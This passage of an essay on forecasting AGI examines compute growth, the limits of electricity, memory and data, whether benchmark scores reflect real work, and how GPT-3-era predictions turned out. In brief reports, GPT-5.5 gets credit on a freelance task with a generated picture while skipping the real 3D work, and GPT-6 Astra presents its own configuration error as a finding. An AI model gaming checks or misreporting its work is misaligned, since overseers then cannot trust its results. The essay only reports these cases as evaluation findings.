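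The figure also shouldn't be applied to the whole industry. McCandlish says Anthropic can't see its competitors' data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A company has an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic is also asking regulators to lower the threshold for covering large developers' models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ training FLOP, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

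### From large runs to many experiments

The disclosure weakens the simplest version of the scaling view, in which forecasters can judge how close AGI is from the size of the largest training run. If a model can advance the frontier with a fraction of the compute that outsiders assumed, charts of training compute are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. The disclosure also counts against the strong scaling hypothesis, which does little to explain why methods should contribute more than size.

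Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Anthropic's spending supports this view. If GPT-3 cost about $5 million and the price of an operation has since fallen in line with the 30% trend, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would cost roughly $330 million, less than 1% of the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic now spends on compute. Even if this estimate is several times too low, final training runs can't account for most of this spending.

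Serving customers must take a large part of an AI lab's compute. Much of the rest goes to experiments that test researchers' ideas. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they divide their compute, which would help forecasters more than another estimate of a single training run.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for the value of experiments:

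software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone raises the pace of progress by 46%, because researchers soon have more ideas than they can test. Doubling compute alone raises it by 37%, and doubling both doubles the pace. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

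The formula matters because Anthropic's progress has recently sped up. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI doing research. Tadepalli argues that a company has good reason to buy more compute for its researchers when they become more productive, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half.

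It is hard to say who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. On both accounts, however, Anthropic's progress depends on something other than the size of its final training runs.

Patel and Han give another reason not to treat algorithms and compute as rivals. They think better model designs have contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable at all, by keeping training stable and stopping chips from running out of memory. Such a design could look almost worthless in a small test and still be essential for a large run.

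All this is close to Sutskever's claim to Musk in June 2017 that progress comes from being able to run big experiments quickly. On this view, compute still matters a great deal, but partly because it helps researchers find new methods, as the weak scaling hypothesis would suggest. That makes progress harder to forecast, because there is no known scaling law for discoveries.

### Electricity, memory and data

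Electricity is the most visible physical limit. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026, as Asianet Newsable reported, that the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. They used about 485 in 2025, so their use would grow by 16% a year. The power needed to train notable models has been doubling every year. The largest runs can grow faster than the industry only for a while, by taking a bigger share of its electricity. The agency also expects slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment to hold back construction.

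Memory chips are already scarce. In December 2026 Android Authority reported an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. The shortage has raised phone prices, and IDC expects manufacturers to ship 180 million phones costing under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. If this demand for memory doubled, it would use up all current capacity. After that, AI computing could grow faster than manufacturers add memory capacity only if designers reduced the memory needed for each operation.

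The limit on data is less clear. According to the AI Index, training sets for language models have been doubling every eight months. At that rate they would be about 180 times larger in five years, and the supply of human writing will not grow nearly that fast. Careful selection gets more out of a fixed collection, and it accounts for much of the gain that Patel and Han measured, but it leaves less text to train on. A developer who filters too strictly has to train on the same text dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger, lower-quality collection.

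Labs therefore also train on synthetic data, text that models produce. Patel and Han did not test how well this works. They say the main source of progress in pretraining would stall if the gains from synthetic data were limited, but they have no particular reason to expect limited gains. Running out of human text is also less of a threat than it seemed when training was almost entirely pretraining, because RL generates its own examples.

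### When spending can no longer multiply

Michael Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*, puts Anthropic's compute deals at $517 billion, a figure from The Information, and OpenAI's total at $750 billion. But if Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling, $517 billion would last it only a little over two years.

A company's spending cannot triple or quadruple every year for long. If a company spending $40 billion a year in late 2026 quadrupled that rate annually, it would be spending $160 billion a year in late 2027, $640 billion in 2028, $2.6 trillion in 2029 and about $10 trillion in 2030, roughly a third of what the US economy now produces in a year. If the rate tripled annually instead, it would still exceed $3 trillion by late 2030.

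The argument that growth in compute will slow around 2030 is that AI companies can multiply their spending from a very small base only once. After that, compute would grow through better-value chips and whatever ordinary revenue growth added to companies' budgets. With cheaper chips alone adding 30% a year, compute would double every 2.6 years. At present, with Anthropic's spending also quadrupling each year, it doubles in about five months.

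Commercial success would not delay the slowdown by much. With spending growing fourfold a year, a company that could afford ten times as much as expected would reach its limit only 1.7 years later. The argument would fail if AI made the economy or chip production grow several times faster. Otherwise, it seems right about the slowdown, although the date could easily be off by a few years in either direction. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also say it is unclear whether compute can keep growing at current rates through 2030, and they examine how a slowdown would change forecasts of AI agents' abilities.

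Slower growth in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too. Researchers would get fewer new chips for experiments, and methods that depend on scale would stop becoming more valuable. But McCandlish expects AI to take over more of the research, which could speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow. By Tadepalli's formula, a lab with a fixed supply of compute would need about 3.5 times as much research labour, human or AI, to double its pace of progress.

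## Benchmark gains as evidence of general capability

Effective compute measures the inputs to AI development. Forecasters judge the resulting capabilities mostly by benchmark scores, which have risen very fast. Humanity's Last Exam, released by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in January 2025, is a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. Long Phan and colleagues, who introduced it, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

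That same month, Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2 and five other models on tasks that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any of the tasks. Anyone who treats benchmark gains as gains in general ability has to explain how one model can produce both results.

### Why forecasters trust the scores

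Scores on very different tests tend to rise together. A model that beats its predecessor at physics questions usually beats it at programming too. Drilling models for particular tests could explain this pattern only if developers were doing it for nearly every test at once.

AI models also reach high scores on new tests sooner than people expect. FrontierMath is a collection of problems that mathematicians wrote to be hard for AI. Benjamin Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. The AI newsletter Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version.

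Drilling is an even weaker explanation for gains on tasks that nobody trained a model to do. GPT-6 Astra, for example, succeeded in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3. In an announcement quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most AI systems built specifically for robots. Fable 5.2 may have learned some of this indirectly, since pretraining text contains plenty about robots, but test preparation alone seems unlikely to get a general model past most of the specialists.

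### One scale for models and tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this shared rise into a number. It uses the same formula that Epoch AI used to estimate algorithmic progress, score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is a model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope.

Adding the same amount to every *C* and every *D* would not change the predicted scores, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

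On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The table shows the scores the formula predicts for these models on WinoGrande and on two invented tests.

| Model | WinoGrande (*D* = 0, α = 1) | Invented medium test (*D* = 2, α = 2) | Invented hard test (*D* = 4, α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83% | 31% | 1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 89% | 54% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 79% | 6% |

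The models' scores differ clearly on the medium test but barely on the hard one. A forecaster with only the hard test would see almost no progress for years and then a sudden rise. Combining tests avoids this problem and lets forecasters compare two models that were never run on the same test, as long as other models and tests link them. Epoch AI sets the scale of its published index so that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

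A single capability index for each model predicts benchmark scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 results. It also predicts METR time horizons, which are not part of the index. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with a METR time horizon to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, then tested the line on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. For GPT-5, the line predicts a time horizon of about three hours, and METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes.

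The common factor is real, but its existence doesn't show what causes it. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies also rise together, because both increase with age. Developers train each new model on more mathematics, code and office work, so its scores in all three could rise even if practice in one did nothing for the others. To show that ability is general, researchers need to train a model on one kind of task and test it on another. Cheng and colleagues did this on a small scale with mathematics problems, and the effects on other tasks were mixed.

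The index also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software tests alone. These gaps are small. The scale is also better at ordering models than at measuring the distance between them, which is a bigger problem for forecasting. The formula doesn't imply that going from 150 to 160 adds as much useful ability as going from 140 to 150.

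### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon measures tasks in a more natural unit, the time they take a person. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on every task six times and fits a curve:

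P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is how long the task takes people, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

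A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long the model can work alone, as people often assume. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The professionals METR hires are also new to the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. Someone who knew the code would need less time. A two-hour horizon means even odds on average across two-hour tasks, but the odds vary from task to task. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

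Success half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14 hours at 50% reliability but only about 1 hour at 80%. Extending the same curve would put the 99% horizon at about eight seconds, though the curve is probably wrong that far from the data. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

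By 2026 METR was running out of long tasks. Most of the tasks in its original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It therefore built a harder set. On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

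The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the earlier analysis and allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. Horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in only about four months at the latest rate. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to better professionals, because those tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

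*How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic criticism that, once METR assumes this type of curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost certainly continue the trend. This criticism is a good reason not to read much into a single new model, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the whole rise, because a model can't get from two hours to 27 without solving a good number of long tasks.

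METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other domains, including self-driving and computer use, often with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The claim that "AI can now do 27-hour tasks" therefore applies to only one part of the economy.

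### Training for the test

A model can score highly because it has already seen the questions, or because its developer trained it on very similar ones. One way to check is to write new questions of the same kind and keep them private. Mercor, a company that supplies AI labs with work by human experts, did this for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations.

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's held-out tasks | Drop in points |
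|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 came last of the five models on the public tasks and first on Mercor's private ones. Mercor's tasks might be harder, but that would lower every score and wouldn't easily explain the change in ranking. It is more likely that the public scores partly reflect preparation, and that developers prepared some models more than others. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that old benchmarks are no longer useful. Even at face value, its results don't support the view that benchmark ability is fake, because the models still scored around 60% on tasks they hadn't seen.

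Models can also get credit without doing the work. METR checks its runs for this by computer and by hand before publishing a result. In one freelance project, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a bathroom and produce realistic pictures from it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was a crude, untextured shape.

### Answers a computer can check

Most benchmarks need an answer that a computer can grade, so they mainly sample the kind of work for which RL is most effective. METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

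Using an AI as the judge doesn't solve this yet. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that opened the project files and inspected them as a client would. Its builders tuned it to match human judgments of four older models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. A forecaster who relied on it would have ranked the models almost correctly but greatly overestimated how much work the two newer models could do.

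METR's November report included tasks with no simple answer. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the professionals on coding and optimisation and were also improving on work that is harder to score. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations and scoring arguments are closer to the decisions of a research director than to the tasks behind the 27-hour figure.

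Tests designed to imitate office work do so only partly. For APEX-Agents, professionals wrote tasks of the kind given to an investment banking analyst, a management consultant or a corporate lawyer, and added irrelevant files. About 90% of the tasks require a text response. The test's makers also used language models to make the tasks harder, and Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* says it is unclear how much this made them differ from actual work.

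### Experienced developers, with and without AI

The best-known evidence of weak transfer is a randomised trial that Joel Becker and colleagues at METR published in July 2025. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

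The leading models at the time had a horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks. This is compatible with the trial's result because the developers knew their projects extremely well and the AI didn't, whereas METR's benchmark compares models with newcomers. But a forecaster who had used the benchmark to predict that result would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, found that AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for newly recruited developers. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought they probably understated the time saved, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which it would have helped most. The refusals are a sign that the tools had become more useful, though the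 first trial is a reason not to rely on developers' impressions.

Todd applies the same caution to AI researchers. In an informal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's Mythos model made them about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that the true figure was around 1.6 times.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. People compare each AI submission with the professional's, and a project counts as automated if they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent automated six projects (2.5%). Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 automated 38 (15.8%).

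This scoring is also all-or-nothing, because a client won't pay for an incomplete floor plan. The low scores of 2025 were good evidence that nobody could yet hand the work over to models, but models could have learned useful skills for it and still scored low.

The index also gives reason to doubt that time horizons measured in software apply to other work. METR's method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, and in software this is broadly true. But in the index's freelance projects, the success rate was flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. Models finish some digital art and coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A longer horizon in software therefore doesn't imply that models can do even the short tasks in other jobs.

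### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get the best agents to do a sample of his regular tasks, and they failed every one. He explains the approach in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. Epoch AI later expanded the test to five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by hand against the requirements it would set for a person.

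In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of these requirements on average. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's house style, but it made a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a simple one.

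In November Fable 5.2 reached 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. The two models have roughly the same ECI score, so they should have done about equally well if the index captured everything that matters for this work. Hong also found that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to check itself. The models did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor.

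The 82% average and the 74.2% score on Humanity's Last Exam measure different things. A correct exam answer needs no further work, while a research report that meets 82% of its requirements goes back to its author for revision. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each of them 82% of the time, it would do the whole task acceptably only about 2% of the time. This can explain much of the contrast between the exam and the job without assuming that the model lacks some further ability. But real requirements are not equally hard, and Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easy ones first. If so, the last 18% could take much longer than the first 82%.

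### Whether real-work scores are rising too

People who expect AGI soon can accept most of these objections and still argue that scores on real work are also rising. The scores have largely risen where researchers have measured them more than once.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (2026) | Better software and larger budgets |
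| Epoch AI's tasks, best model | 65% (October 2026) | 82% (November 2026) | Only one of the two leading models improved |
| METR's developers, time taken with AI | 19% longer (2025) | 18% less (February 2026) | Wide uncertainty and selective participation |

The rise on the Remote Labor Index is the most impressive. Some of it came from the set-up, since the later agents had up to 24 hours per project, professional software and a second agent to criticise their drafts. But Opus 4.8 had the same help and scored 8.3%, about half of Fable 5's score. Fable 5 did have a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more to run. Mowshowitz reports another large gain for Fable 5.2 and thinks it shows that the model can do work that earlier models couldn't.

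Epoch AI's two rounds are only weeks apart and cover a handful of tasks, so Fable's 17-point gain could easily exaggerate the trend. The test also hides progress, since models will always look unready if Epoch AI removes each task they master. It dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the company now partly automates that step in its daily work.

The strongest evidence against the reply comes from inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from the ECI with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. This doesn't quite refute METR, which had warned that its tasks are much tidier than real work. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, messy work would trail the benchmark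 by only about a year and a half at the latest doubling rate. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Five months at one company is a short record, but if the gap kept widening, extending METR's line would give increasingly premature dates for real research work.

Todd prefers revenue as a measure because it is the hardest to game. By his count, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. Customers presumably wouldn't pay so much more for models that had only got better at benchmarks. But they will also pay for a draft that a person has to fix, so revenue can grow very fast while the number of jobs an AI can do unaided stays small.

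Benchmark gains are therefore a good reason to expect the next model to do better at real work, but they predict the size of the improvement poorly. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on an index built from dozens of benchmarks, yet Epoch AI would have had to redo more of Astra's work than of Fable's.

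## How the predictions made around GPT-3 turned out

Another way to test the scaling beliefs is to check the predictions people made from them when GPT-3 was new. Gwern Branwen made predictions in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) and again in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), which looked two years ahead. Branwen later added notes to the 2022 piece on what had come true. On 7 August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, posted *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, a year-by-year story covering 2022 to 2026. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023) is a blogger's follow-up to a 2020 Facebook post that put AGI one to three years away. Among the sceptics, the blogger nostalgebraist wrote *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), and Gary Marcus made several specific claims in 2022.

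The table uses the same rule for believers' and sceptics' predictions. A prediction is right if it came true by its own date, or by December 2026 if it had none. It is partly right if it came true late, by a different route than predicted, or only in part.

| Prediction | Author and date | Outcome | Belief it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models will keep bringing large gains | Branwen, 2020 | Right | Abilities arrive with scale |
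| Models with trillions of parameters will be feasible and useful | Branwen, 2020 | Partly right: they use only a fraction of their parameters at a time | Compute keeps rising |
| GPT-3 is unlikely to start an arms race | Branwen, 2020 | Wrong | Investment keeps rising |
| AGI will arrive in one to three years | Facebook post, 2020 | Wrong | Abilities arrive with scale |
| Larger models will automate routine language work | nostalgebraist, 2021 | Right, for the most part | Abilities arrive with scale |
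| Little will come of their abstract reasoning | nostalgebraist, 2021 | Wrong | Prediction amounts to intelligence |
| In 2023, AI revenue will repay training costs within about a year | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Right | Investment keeps rising |
| The chip shortage will ease in 2024 | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Wrong | Compute keeps rising |
| By 2025, the fashion will be to run models for longer, not to enlarge them | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Right | Abilities arrive with scale |
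| Agents will arrive in 2025 through training on games | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Partly right: agents came by another route | General methods win |
| AI propaganda will split the internet into separate camps | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Wrong | None |
| AI assistants will arrive in 2026 | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Right | Abilities arrive with scale |
| Deep learning may already be near diminishing returns | Marcus, March 2022 | Wrong: GPT-4 came a year later | Abilities arrive with scale |
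| In 2029, AI will manage at most two of five listed tasks | Marcus, May 2022 | Undecided | Abilities arrive with scale |
| No dense model will have more parameters than Google's PaLM | Branwen, 2022 | Right, as far as developers have disclosed | Compute keeps rising |
| Large companies will not give the public direct access to their models | Branwen, 2022 | Wrong | None |
| Video will be the next medium that AI masters | Branwen, 2022 | Right | General methods win |
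| Automated theorem proving may be near a breakthrough | Branwen, 2022 | Partly right: it came after the two years | Abilities arrive with scale |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | Branwen, 2022 | Partly right | None |
| Scale will make image models robust to adversarial examples | Branwen, 2022 | Wrong by its date | Abilities arrive with scale |
| Continual learning will come naturally from training online | Branwen, 2022 | Wrong by its date | Abilities arrive with scale |

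In total, seven predictions were right, four were partly right, nine were wrong and one is undecided. The proportions mean little, because these authors made many other predictions and a different selection would give different totals. The kinds of predictions that failed are more informative.

### What companies would do

Branwen's worst predictions were about companies. In 2020 Branwen thought that few organisations would change their approach to research because of GPT-3, and that OpenAI's rivals lacked the conviction to catch up until it was too late. This looked right for about a year. But by May 2022 Branwen reported that several organisations had trained their own versions of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling. Serious competition began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

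The same release disproved Branwen's newer forecast, that the largest companies would fear bad publicity too much to let people use their models directly. Branwen had expected them to keep the models behind the scenes, ranking search results and answering questions. Branwen now calls this "the most important wrong prediction", but doesn't feel bad about it, because nobody at OpenAI foresaw how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient web page would be. That is a fair excuse for missing the date, but less so for stating so flatly that the companies would hold back.

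These mistakes make the scaling view look stronger, because one of its best-known advocates expected timid managers to slow scaling down, and investment grew much faster than he or she expected. But the scaling hypothesis is a claim about neural networks and doesn't predict what company boards will do, so the growth in spending isn't evidence for it.

Kokotajlo's predictions about AI revenue and training costs held up well, but his prediction about chip factories did not. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $2 billion and training a leading model cost more than $100 million. Few people in 2021 had expected figures like these. He also predicted American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. But he expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) counts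 seven that opened between 2022 and 2024, of which three could make chips relevant to AI and none could make the most advanced ones.

### What scale alone would bring

In 2020 Branwen expected models to grow towards trillions of parameters, in line with the scaling laws of the time. After the Chinchilla results contradicted those laws, Branwen predicted in 2022 that PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token). Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest dense models disclosed since then, has 405 billion. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Branwen had said in 2020 that such designs were not comparable to GPT-3.

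Predictions about model size are hard to check because developers keep it secret. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4* reviews its author's forecasts of the model's properties, made from scaling laws a month before its release. Only some could be checked because OpenAI published so little about GPT-4's training. Branwen's projection of the loss of a future GPT-4 is no easier to check, since OpenAI has published GPT-4's loss only on its own code.

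The forecasts about adversarial examples and continual learning are the clearest tests of the strong scaling hypothesis in the table, because each predicts that a particular ability will come from size without any new method. Neither came true. Branwen later wrote that researchers abandoned the work on adversarial examples, partly because the field turned to small models. He also wrote that scaling research still strongly supports the idea that scale brings continual learning, but that nobody uses it in practice. That assessment is generous, since Hassabis still counts continual learning among the missing abilities and today's agents mostly get round the problem by keeping written notes.

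Some of Branwen's notes are too harsh, judged from 2026. In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could play games, chat and control a robot arm. Branwen then expected a successor that could also program and handle web forms and spreadsheets, and thought general-purpose agents might appear almost overnight. Google dropped the project after ChatGPT, and Branwen marked the forecast "unknown". General models can now do most of these tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 beat most specialised systems on a simulated robot test. But the general models developed from language models, and companies sell access to them, whereas Branwen thought the owner of such an agent would keep it and "sell employees".

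Branwen's guess about mathematics also turned out better than Branwen's notes suggest. Branwen had predicted that at least one development would surprise everybody, suggested "Perhaps math?", and later named ChatGPT as the surprise. The case for mathematics was that language models were getting good at code and step-by-step reasoning, and that developers could combine them with a search through possible proofs. DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, two months after Branwen's two-year forecast period ended, and the results of 2026 went far beyond anything in the essay.

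Branwen thought that video was already solved in principle and needed only more computation and engineering, and OpenAI demonstrated its video generator Sora in February 2024. The forecast about self-driving cars was less accurate. Branwen argued that a car can't carry a large model, that driving demands extreme reliability, and that the existing companies were too cautious and too attached to their old hardware. Cruise lost its permit to run driverless cars in California in October 2023, but by May 2024 Waymo, which Branwen had singled out for its caution, was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. The only later note in that passage is about Japanese carmakers and hydrogen, and doesn't address Waymo's growth.

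### Why larger models might disappoint

nostalgebraist had used every new GPT model almost from the day it came out, and accepted most of the case for scaling. He divided it into four steps:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering a language model's loss.
2. The loss may fall all the way to the unpredictability of text itself.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in human text would have a large share of all human abilities.
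4. The loss falls fast enough, in terms of intelligence, to matter soon.

He rejected only the last step of the argument. He thought the argument was urgent if a noticeable gain in intelligence took ten times the compute, but irrelevant if the multiple had a hundred zeros. The abilities people care about might also appear only with the last tiny reduction in loss. Believers answered that GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2, so he set out to show that nobody had measured this properly.

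A language model only continues text. Unlike a mouse in a maze with food at the end, it has no incentive to show what it can do, so a prompt tests both whether it can guess what the tester wants and whether it can do the task. Larger models are better at both, so a higher score doesn't show how much of the gain came from each. On most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been fine-tuned for each task. According to nostalgebraist, either GPT-3 was far smarter than the tests showed or its extra size had added hardly anything.

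He suspected that increasing a model's size mostly made its existing abilities more reliable. He quoted a summary of a Harry Potter film in which GPT-3 had Dumbledore die and then appear in the hospital wing, and predicted that GPT-4 would make such mistakes a little less often. He expected future models to be useful but "banal", producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning but led to little.

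This was a much better argument than most sceptics made, and the first half of his dilemma was probably correct. A blogger called janus replied to the post and described asking GPT-3 to sort five numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time when the request was in plain English, 50% with ten examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like documentation for a Python program and contained no examples. GPT-3 had an ability that most prompts failed to bring out. Branwen had already been making this point with his slogan that sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not its absence.

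janus also identified where the forecast would go wrong. When a task takes many steps, making each step slightly more reliable can turn a useless model into a useful one. Raising the success rate of each step from 99% to 99.9% lifts the odds of finishing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. "De-noising", as nostalgebraist called it, can therefore produce what looks from outside like a new ability. He answered that ordinary writing takes many steps too and improves smoothly, so the effect must depend on how hard the steps are. This is true, but a lot of valuable work turned out to consist of hard steps.

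He had doubts of his own by the time he published the draft in November 2021, four months after writing it. He noted in the text that he no longer fully endorsed it, that a fairer method for testing GPT models already existed, and that early BIG-Bench results included the kind of sudden improvement he had said hardly ever happened. The mathematics AI models did in 2026 refutes his prediction about abstract reasoning. His doubt about the last step holds up better as a narrow claim about pretraining, since OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and much of the progress in reasoning came from RL. But GPT-4 still counts against that claim, because it was a large improvement on GPT-3 at a scale OpenAI could afford.

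### Marcus's claims

In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus suggested that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. GPT-4 appeared a year later. Marcus can point out that OpenAI's pretraining loss stalled after GPT-4, but he wrote the essay before that model appeared, and because he said only that deep learning "might" be approaching diminishing returns, almost no outcome could have proved him wrong.

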